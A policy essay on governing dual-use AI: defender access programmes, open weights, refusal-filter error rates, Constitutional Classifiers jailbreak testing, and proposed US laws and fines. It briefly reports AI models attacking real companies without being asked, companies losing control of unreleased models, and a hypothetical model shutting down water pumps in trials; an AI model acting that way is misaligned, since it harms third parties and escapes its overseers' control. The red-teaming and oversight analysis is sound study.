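Giving defenders access first still seems right for software flaws. The realistic alternatives are to release the capability to everyone at once, which gives defenders no head start, or to withhold it from everyone while rivals catch up. The case is much weaker in biology, where a head start of a few months may not be enough to develop a single vaccine. The justification for access programmes for life scientists therefore has to be the research they make possible.

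### People the programmes leave out

Giving only some defenders early access to a model leaves the others exposed. An attacker who can no longer break into a large bank may turn to a small one that never had access.

Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. That tier covers much defensive work, but a skilled amateur who wants to write exploits has to join an approved organization. A two-person testing firm founded last month would need an accreditation, a recent public credit for finding a flaw or similar proof in the firm's own name, even if its founders had strong records. This rule guards against criminals, who can register a company in an afternoon. A probationary tier for new firms would be fairer, with a few users, closer monitoring and a review after three months.

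Some organizations also lack access because of where they are based. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organizations could use it, and the company was working with the US government to admit others. Price is probably a smaller obstacle. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $1,200. A health ministry in a poor country might be able to pay for the scan more easily than it could hire engineers to fix the problems found.

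Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June House draft would have required AI companies to give US developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws. A maintainer in Nairobi whose code runs in American hospitals would apparently not have qualified. It would make more sense to base eligibility on how many systems depend on the code.

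### Privacy

A defender who asks a model for help may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If a developer stored thirty days of these conversations from hundreds of companies, they would be a very valuable target for spies. But a developer that stores no conversations can't investigate misuse.

Anthropic's answer is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it has begun to phase in. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated monitoring still checks them. By default, the customer does any human review. This should work well when an honest bank has one dishonest employee, but it would work badly if the customer itself were dishonest, because the people reviewing the warnings would be the ones who had caused them. For the tiers that allow exploit writing, someone outside the customer's organization should see serious warnings.

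### Companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Several launch partners sell security products, and a rival without the model might not be able to match them. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools, so they judge applications from companies that may compete with them. There is no sign that either has refused an applicant for being a competitor, but an applicant would have trouble telling if that had happened.

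The companies can reply that someone has to decide, and that they know most about what their models can do. They would also bear much of the blame if an approved user attacked a hospital. Handing the decision to the government would not guarantee fairness. The June order barred foreigners regardless of their work, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to US organizations first.

Public criteria would help. Anthropic's are already fairly detailed, but OpenAI's are vaguer. One of OpenAI's criteria is whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives a rejected firm little idea of what to change.

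Under either set of criteria, applicants would still need a way to appeal. They can reapply to Anthropic after a week, but the same company decides again. An outside panel could hear appeals against refusals and removals within, say, two weeks, though removals would still take effect immediately. Detailed reasons might help a spy write a better application, so the panel could see the whole file while the applicant got a shorter explanation. All developers could also accept a single accreditation, so that honest firms had to prove themselves only once. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might be ideal for this kind of work in the medium term.

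### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights object to having a gatekeeper at all. A researcher who has downloaded a model can examine its inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A start-up can build on it without depending on a larger rival. The June order is a strong argument for this independence, since a foreign hospital running a downloaded model would have kept access to it that night. Open weights also remove the privacy objection, because nobody else holds the logs.

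Opponents reply that publication is the one step a developer can't take back, whatever it later learns about the model. Supporters may answer that a foreign company will publish a similar model anyway. That is a good argument once such a model exists, since one more adds little risk, but it is weak for the first model with a dangerous ability, because that release determines when the defenders' lead time ends.

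Much of the disagreement is about the size of the possible harm. Suppose open release brings $200 million more in benefits than a hosted service, and there is a 2% chance that users later discover a dangerous ability that causes $100 million of harm a month. A developer could end the harm from a hosted model after one month by withdrawing it, while harm from open weights would continue for the 18 months that defenders needed for repairs. The expected harm is $2 million for the hosted model and $36 million for the open one, so open release is better. If the harm were $1 billion a month, the figures would be $20 million and $360 million, and the hosted service would be better.

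This suggests that open release should come last. A developer could first offer the model as a service, let defenders use it, and publish the weights once the urgent repairs are finished. Before publishing, it should test a version with the refusals trained away, since attackers will soon have one. If a model has abilities that nobody can defend against, such as giving substantial help with designing a pathogen, its weights should stay closed.

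A law can end open-weight release without mentioning it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading developers to be able to shut down their models, but developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Those developers could therefore keep publishing weights only if the requirement were limited to the copies they run themselves.

The complaint that the SAFE AI draft would end open-weight release raises the same issue. Government testing before deployment would still allow open release, because a developer could pass the tests and then publish the weights. An emergency power to stop dangerous models would also allow it, although an order would come too late for copies already downloaded. Open release would end if approval depended on the developer's ability to withdraw the model later, or on safeguards that users could not remove. Legislators who want to keep open release possible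 should therefore specify which copies each duty covers and set the level of danger above which developers may not publish weights.

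## Restricting harmful uses while leaving beneficial ones open

Most people who use a model never apply for verified access, so the developer can judge them by little except their requests. A model that answers every question about the weak points of pump controllers helps some attackers, but one that refuses them all leaves engineers at utilities to find those weak points without its help.

Every restriction on a dual-use ability has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful uses that get past the restriction, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate uses that it stops. A stricter rule usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. To lower both, the developer needs better information, such as who is asking or what they asked before. Laws also have both error rates. For example, a licensing rule can miss a dangerous model and burden a harmless one.

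### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests will be malicious. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many false flags.

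Suppose a second check examines only the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 90 malicious and 100 legitimate requests remain flagged, so about 47% of the flags are correct, but about five more malicious requests get through.

| | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 95 of 100 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
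| Both checks, with independent errors | About 90 of 100 | About 100 | 47% |
| Both checks, with shared errors | About 90 of 100 | About 3,000 | 2.9% |

The 47% figure depends on the two checks making mistakes for different reasons. If the filter flags a vaccine researcher because her question names a dangerous virus, a second check that reads the same question may make the same mistake. The last row shows the result if the second check keeps 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%. Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different information, for example when the second one looks at the account's history.

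If a flag is right only 47% of the time, someone should read the conversation before the developer closes the account. This review is practical after the second filter. At five minutes per flag, staff would need 16 hours a day to review what remains, compared with about 840 hours to review everything from the first filter. However, review happens after the model has answered, so for the most dangerous requests the developer has to block first and accept more false alarms.

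An attacker can also reword a request and try again. If the filter has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, 20 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest looking at a user's behaviour across many outputs. With the first filter's error rates, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm but only about a 0.4% chance of five or more, while an attacker who sends 20 malicious requests would typically set off 19.

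This method works badly for a toxicologist. Almost every question she sends contains words that trigger the filter, so her false alarms are not independent and her account soon looks like an attacker's. The usual remedy is a verified-user programme.

### The misuse-use tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They count only intentional harm as misuse, so the tradeoff doesn't cover a model that breaks into a company's systems without anyone asking it to. They judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

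value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use).

A restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

In the filter example, there is one misuse for every 100,000 uses, and the first filter is 950 times as likely to catch a misuse as a legitimate use (95% against 0.1%). It therefore blocks about 105 legitimate uses for every misuse. If blocking a request removes all of its harm or all of its value, the filter is worthwhile only if the average misuse does at least 105 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. With both checks, the harm needs to be only about 1.1 times as large.

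The second check is not always an improvement, though, because it lets through about five more malicious requests while sparing about 9,900 legitimate ones. If a malicious request does more than about 2,100 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, the developer should refuse at the first flag. A request for help with a fake login page could go through both checks, but one that might help someone make a virus more contagious should be refused at the first flag.

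The calculation assumes that wrongly refused requests are as valuable as the average request. But filters for dangerous biology refuse biologists far more often than people who want a cooking recipe, and the biologists' requests may be worth much more. The calculation also assumes that refused attackers give up. If half of them get the same answer from a model they can download, the filter prevents only half as much harm, so the harm per request would have to be twice as large to justify it.

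### Restricting the ability or acting later

An ability leads to harm in steps, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain. Someone first obtains the capabilities they need, which can include ordinary things such as chemicals or social media accounts. The misuse then causes harm, for instance when people believe a fake video. Afterwards, others can respond by punishing the culprit or changing the rules.

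Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the later steps, because people know more by then. A developer that receives a question about breaking into a network can't tell who owns the network, but a prosecutor can find out whether the owner gave permission. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict the ability itself when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large and most legitimate uses can be spared.

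They see the design of toxins as a good case for restriction. In 2021, two researchers altered MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending every possible target against such chemicals would be extremely difficult, and punishment comes too late for the victims. Developers could offer drug-discovery models only through a service that withholds highly toxic compounds from everyone except approved scientists working on countermeasures.

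But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined chemist could build another. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think controls on the physical ingredients, such as screening orders at chemical synthesis companies, probably matter even more than controls on the AI.

Spear phishing, which is fraud by personalized message, gives much weaker grounds for restricting a model's ability to write such messages. A message asking an accountant to open an invoice looks much the same whether or not the invoice is real, so a filter strict enough to stop the fraud would also block much ordinary business writing. Email providers can instead screen messages on arrival, and banks can look for unusual payments. The law can encourage both. In the United States, a cardholder can dispute unauthorized charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

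Filters on an image generator's prompts are easy to get around, since a user who can't ask for blood can ask for a puddle of red liquid. They may also block harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a swimmer doing the breaststroke. Anderljung and Hazell prefer that developers put invisible marks in the images. These marks hardly affect honest users, and social media platforms can use them to label or remove harmful images.

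Identifying AI output without such marks is harder. An OpenAI classifier recognized 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. If a tenth of all messages were AI-written, only about a quarter of the messages it flagged would actually be AI-written.

Developers also have a reason to keep the details of their detection methods secret, because attackers could use them to evade detection. They can still publish the methods' error rates, which outsiders need to judge whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its harms.

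### How well filters work in practice

Anthropic's researchers published detailed measurements of one design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote plain-language rules, mainly about dangerous weapons, defining acceptable and unacceptable content. Language models generated examples for each rule, which the researchers used to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

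Of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. At 10 million requests a day, that difference would mean 38,000 more refusals a day, nearly four times as many as in the invented example. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

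People did better than the machine-written prompts. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system in February 2025, 339 people took part and four got through all eight levels. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version that works much like the two checks in the example. The first stage uses little computation to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read everything. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found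 no universal jailbreak.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Cheap screen, then a classifier that reads the whole exchange |
| Resistance to attack | 4.4% of machine-written attacks succeeded | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Cost | 23.7% more computation | One-fortieth of the cost of a single large classifier |

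The two versions faced different attacks, so the figures do not show how much harder the newer one is to defeat. The fall in refusals and cost is much clearer. These rates do not apply when a filter is off, as it was for the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview.

An average refusal rate can also hide a serious burden on a small group. Suppose that people who study toxins or dangerous viruses send 0.1% of a service's requests and receive all of its wrongful refusals. If the service wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, it refuses half of the requests from these researchers.

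The gap between OpenAI's ordinary model and its version for vetted users suggests that refusals have hindered security defenders. Some of that gap may come from the vetted version's specialized training rather than from fewer refusals, but an authorized tester with only the ordinary model was getting very little help. Fable passes life scientists' questions to another model, which hinders them less than a refusal would, but they still don't get the best model's help.

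Developers could report refusal rates separately for groups such as virologists and network defenders. Volunteers from each profession could supply a few hundred real questions a year, and an outside body could count how many the model refused.

### Four ways to aim a law

A law can target what people do with AI, how much computation went into a model, what the model can do, or how large its developer is.

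The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, targets a use. It began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. A ban suits these apps because they have almost no legitimate use, so false alarms hardly matter. Anderljung and Hazell had given DeepNude, an early app of this kind, as an example of an ability that would be better avoided altogether. A general image editor is harder to regulate because most of its users never try to make such images, and legislators have to decide how much its developer must do to stop the few who do.

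Computation is easy to measure, and a developer knows how much it plans to use before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because it doesn't reflect what the training data contained, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability.

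Measured capability is closer to what legislators care about. A law could require stronger safeguards for any model that can, for example, break into a defended network unaided. But nobody knows whether such a law applies to a model until someone has tested the model, and a developer that prefers not to know could avoid testing, so the law also needs a rule for who has to test.

Rules based on company size spare small firms the cost of compliance. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that linking coverage to large investments in AI research and development would let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A large company's mistake can also do more damage when millions of people use the product. But a small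 company's model can be just as dangerous, particularly if the company publishes the weights.

The FRONTIER Act combines these approaches. In the July text listed by LegiScan, anyone who starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations has basic duties, such as reporting incidents. A "large" developer must also hire an auditor every year and publish a safety framework that includes the developer's own capability thresholds. To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must together have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

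This tier applies only when both conditions hold, so it leaves out research companies with little revenue, as the tier for very large developers does. Requiring either high revenue or high spending would close this gap. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Obernolte, who led the July version with Representative Trahan, had not formally joined her November revision by 4 December.

### Three hard cases

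Each approach goes wrong on different models. The table shows how each would work if a law relied on it alone.

| | Small biology model | Cheap model with a frontier ability | Large harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Punishes someone who makes a weapon, usually afterwards | Punishes an attacker, usually afterwards | Leaves it alone |
| Computation | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it |
| Measured capability | Covers it, if someone tests it | Covers it, if someone tests it | Leaves it alone once tests show that it is harmless |
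| Company size | Misses it if a university or start-up built it | Misses it if a start-up built it | Covers it if the developer is large |

Suppose a university trains a model on protein and genome data with 10²³ operations, and it turns out to be good at designing toxins. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it, because the model used a thousandth of the threshold and is not general-purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which comes much closer to covering it. But a threshold low enough to cover every tool like MegaSyn, which ran on an old laptop, would also cover much of academic biology. A legislator could instead require a short safety test for models that design toxins or viruses, whatever their size, and exempt other biology models. Screening chemical and DNA orders would provide some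 protection against untested tools.

A start-up would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act if it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, partly on a leading model's answers, even if the model could find and exploit software flaws as well as the leading model can. If the start-up instead downloaded a frontier model and modified it, the bill would probably apply, because the count of operations includes the original training run and any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Training on another model's answers, called distillation, creates a new model with a new training run, so the count starts from zero.

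More models will probably fall outside the rules in this way as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years. The July text requires the Commerce Department to consider such advances when it reviews the thresholds every two years, but allows it only to raise them. This prevents officials from gradually extending the rules to small firms, which the sponsors wanted to protect, but it also prevents them from lowering the threshold to cover a dangerous model they learn of below it.

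The AI Act handles this case better. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. Congress could give the Commerce Department a similar power to designate individual models, subject to appeal, but not to lower the threshold for everyone.

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a general language model for translating and summarizing documents, and tests show no ability to hack or to help with dangerous biology. A threshold based on computation would still cover the model. This mistake is tolerable if the developer only has to file a report and run a set of tests, but much more serious if the model is banned or must wait a year for a licence. The AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk,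 and a bill could likewise exempt a model from the heavier duties once tests had shown it to be harmless. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models, so it already excludes some large systems, such as a model that only forecasts the weather.

The best arrangement screens models in two stages. The first is a simple check of how much computation was used to train a model. It can flag too many models, as long as a flag leads only to testing. The tests then determine which models need expensive safeguards. A company's size can determine how much paperwork it has to do, but a small company with a dangerous model should still have to protect it. Because models that the first stage doesn't flag never reach the second, regulators also need to be able to designate individual models that are specialized or cheap to train.

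Even a model that reaches the second check may pose some risk and still be worth releasing. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, which auditors would apply to very large developers, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the misuse-use tradeoff, but auditors would have difficulty estimating the benefits of a model that nobody has used yet. The standard could also justify a larger risk of disaster for a more profitable model, even though the people who would suffer the disaster may not share in the profits.

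The bill also excludes harm from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook wouldn't cause a false alarm. The exclusion could be too broad if officials applied it to a model that assembled a weapon design from facts scattered across 50 papers, because each fact would be public even though the complete design was not.

### Should the law regulate only uses?

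Supporters of regulating only uses can argue that it leads to fewer errors, because a court judging an act can examine intent, permission and damage, while a developer or regulator restricting an ability has to guess all three in advance. Fraud and hacking are already crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. The great majority of users, who do nothing wrong, would face no filters or waiting lists, and no company or official would decide who may have a powerful model. Legislators would not have to keep revising thresholds as the technology changed. Courts could also punish people before they cause harm, because the law covers attempts.

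Society has adapted to some misuse in this way. In 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to the state of Idaho about its Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them how the comments were written. Partly as a result, the federal government's portal for public comments now has security measures such as CAPTCHAs. GPT-2 remained available, so people could keep using it for other purposes.

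This approach works only if someone can repair the harm and the threat of punishment can deter the culprit. Idaho could discard the comments, but nobody can recall a contagious virus. Suppose a thief expects to gain $100,000 from an attack and considers the likely prison sentence as bad as losing $1 million. A chance of conviction above 10% is enough to deter that thief. It would not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and expects to die too, or a foreign intelligence officer who will never be tried in an American court.

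The police may also be unable to find the culprit. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no developer has a record of the requests. In the Claude incidents, the models attacked real companies without any user asking them to, so no one could have been punished under a law that applied only to users.

Supporters can reply that the law should control the dangerous materials instead of the model. This is a good answer for biological and chemical weapons, since a design is harmless until someone makes it, but controls on materials also fail sometimes. If screening misses 10% of dangerous orders and restrictions on models miss 5% of requests for a design, the two together miss only 0.5% of attempts, provided they fail independently. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, restricting the model as well is worth a fair number of wrongly refused questions.

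Software attacks need no special materials, so controlling materials cannot prevent them. But much of the damage can be repaired, and defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Laws on how models are used can therefore be the main safeguard, supported by logs that help the police find attackers and by temporary limits on the most dangerous abilities while defenders repair their systems. An attack on a hospital or a water supply can still kill people before anyone repairs the damage, so limits on models that can carry out such attacks unaided should last longer than limits on models that only help a programmer find a flaw.

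## Making the duties binding

A developer can publish a careful safety policy and then abandon it when a rival is about to release a better model. Suppose a company has promised to test each new model for 20 days on controllers like those that run water pumps, and on the fifth day its main competitor announces a launch. The company is much more likely to finish the tests if a law requires them, a regulator would notice if it stopped early, and the penalty would cost more than the delay. The regulator also needs enough money and staff to bring a case.

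### What the White House accord can do

The White House accord has none of these legal supports. The heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September 2026, and its four commitments had no deadlines. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after its Super Intelligence Force met the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

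The advantage of an accord is speed. The companies have four weeks to hire auditors, whereas most duties in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. Common dates also reduce each chief executive's fear of falling behind, because five competitors have promised to accept the same burden. If Congress later requires audits, the auditors will already have some experience.

But a company could keep these promises without becoming any safer. It could hire an auditor on 30 December, ask the auditor to check only whether its safety team exists, and set no date for the report. A company that already has a safety team can meet that commitment without changing anything. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor, but they will have trouble judging standards the company wrote for itself.

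An accord also leaves out companies that don't sign. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require them at every company.

The government can still pressure a signatory that breaks its word, for example by no longer buying its products, but a later administration may not care about the accord.

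State law could make some of the promises enforceable. California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a company wrote its accord commitments into that framework, ignoring them would violate the law. The company could still remove them but would have to publish its reasons.

### What a violation costs

Maximum fines differ greatly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. The Act would also allow fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and would make wilful disobedience a crime. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer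 of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns an extra $40 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing its model 60 days early. The table assumes that each law covers the omission, a court treats it as one violation, and the developer pays the maximum fine.

| Rule | Maximum fine in this example | Chance of a fine at which skipping stops being profitable |
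|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | None; even a certain fine leaves a profit of $39 million |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | None, for the same reason |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | $60 million | 67% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 7% |

The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to charge $600 million for one missing assessment. A fine based on revenue can still deter a very large company, whereas a fixed amount that would ruin a start-up may be a minor expense for Google. Daily fines also give a company a reason to correct a violation quickly.

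It is too early to know how large fines will be in practice. California's law has been in force for 11 months, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. Companies have other reasons to comply, since a public case can drive away customers and staff, but the fines in the state laws are too small to change a decision worth tens of millions of dollars.

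Lawsuits also make violations expensive, and a victim can bring one without waiting for a regulator. The federal framework that OpenAI proposed on 2 June would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the framework, Khan (2026) calls audits and disclosure a "detection layer" and liability the "consequence layer". Khan objects that the framework leaves out the details that would decide a case: how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the rules protects a developer from a claim or only counts as evidence in its favour.

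Suppose a model breaks into a small company during a test, and the company spends $200,000 on investigators. The company would get nothing under a law that covered only severe harm. Under ordinary negligence law, it would have to show that the developer had been careless, perhaps by leaving the test connected to the internet. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That rule fits this case much better. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a general duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

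Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent $1 trillion of harm than to prevent $50 billion. Compensation also comes too late for anyone who has died. For harms of this size, a regulator needs to act before the model is in use.

### Three designs for a federal law

The three main bills all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they leave to the developer.

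The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to developers. Hashim and colleagues note that it contains no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for what developers' safety frameworks must address, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds.

MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

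The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. It is also the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

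| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | Frameworks, disclosure and audits | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Who examines the developer or model | Private auditors | Private auditors | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Normal position before release | The developer decides | The developer waits for approval | The model must meet the standards |
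| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Suppose a new model shuts down a set of water pumps in three of 20 trials, and the developer's own policy forbids release only at ten. Under FRONTIER, the developer could release the model. An auditor could report that the threshold was too lax, but the government could stop the release only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model until the government approved it. Under SAFE AI, a federal limit of one success in 20 trials would block the release whatever the developer's policy allowed. But that limit might not exist for the first 18 months, and until it did, the government would have to rely on its emergency powers.

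FRONTIER looks weak in this example because the developer chose a bad threshold. If the developer had chosen one in 20 and the government had set its limit at one in ten, the developer's own rule would have protected the public better. SAFE AI would let a cautious developer stay below the federal limit, but it would also give a careless developer official support for releasing the model.

### Disclosure, standards or a licence

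In the American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey argues for starting with transparency because detailed rules go out of date quickly. A disclosure rule lasts longer because it can require a company to report whatever tests it currently uses. Khan adds that a disclosure law is quick to set up because Congress can adapt the reports that companies, California and the EU already use. Disclosure can also have legal force if the law punishes a company for breaking its own published promises.

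Supporters of binding standards reply that a company can publish a weak policy and follow it perfectly. On 16 September, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made this case in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They want the government, not AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards. In their view, companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies keep their commitments. A company that gains hundreds of millions of dollars from a release also has an obvious reason to set low standards for itself.

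The argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be undone. If a model can help someone make a contagious virus, a fine after its release comes too late to prevent the harm. Licensing requires the developer to show that the model is acceptable before releasing it. It also spares officials from having to prove an emergency in the few days before a launch, which may be impossible. The drawbacks are that licensing also delays harmless models and gives officials power over which companies may sell their products. A large company can afford to wait three months for approval, but a start-up may run out of money.

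The coalition welcomes voluntary transparency as a step forward, and Bailey presents disclosure as the place to start. All sides could support published policies and incident reports, so they disagree less than their labels suggest. They disagree about what should happen when the evidence is incomplete. If only disclosure is mandatory, the developer may release the model and explain why, while under a licensing system it has to wait. A binding standard allows release if the model passes the required tests, so the outcome depends on whether those tests cover the danger.

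They also disagree about how fast a government can update its tests and rules. If a test stays useful for six months, an agency can keep up by replacing it every six months, but an agency that replaces it once a year will be using an obsolete test half the time. Congress could help by writing a goal into the statute, such as preventing models from giving substantial help with attacks on utilities, and letting the agency choose the tests. But Khan points out that a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons to change binding rules. This slows revision, but also makes it harder for companies to influence the rules in private.

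Bailey's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, which Khan says include loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The coalition's argument is strongest where good tests exist but a company's incentives are poor, as with many kinds of hacking. Licensing makes most sense for a small number of models that could cause irreversible harm. A single law could use all three approaches, but the regulator would have to be good at collecting reports, writing standards and deciding license applications.

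### A test that the developer can outwait

OpenAI's June framework shows how a mandatory test can be almost voluntary in practice. Developers would have to put the most capable models through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

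This design prevents officials from holding up a product indefinitely, and its deadline forces the agency to set priorities. For moderate risks, a published warning may be enough, because customers can refuse to buy the model. But Khan objects that disclosure and later lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe, and that the rule is weakest when the agency is busiest.

Suppose CAISI can evaluate four models a month and has a 30-day deadline. If developers submit ten models in one month, six go on sale untested. This could happen without coordination, because developers already tend to release models soon after their rivals do. A company with a worrying model could also choose to submit it in a busy month.

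If untested models had to wait instead, six harmless products might be held up in April, and a shortage of government staff would slow the whole industry. Khan suggests a time-limited extension. For example, CAISI could get 30 more days to test a model whose early results were alarming, while the developer offered it only to verified customers. This would remove any benefit to developers from overloading the agency and prevent the agency from delaying a decision indefinitely.

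More staff would make the choice of default less important. The June House draft would have raised CAISI's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year, moved the agency out of NIST, and given it what LawAI describes as a "quasi-regulatory" role. If one skilled tester cost $500,000 a year including equipment, $15 million would pay for 30 testers and $100 million for 200. Khan thinks expert staff and secure facilities for classified work would be harder to afford than computing power for tests.

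The July FRONTIER text was a step backward on this point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have been responsible for almost everything, yet the bill created the position in one line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and auditors and to set up confidential reporting channels. The bill authorized no budget and gave no special power to hire experts at higher pay. It also didn't mention CAISI, so the new office could not count on taking over the staff who already knew how to test models. A fine of $1 million a day would matter little with such a weak office, because nobody would have time to build a case.

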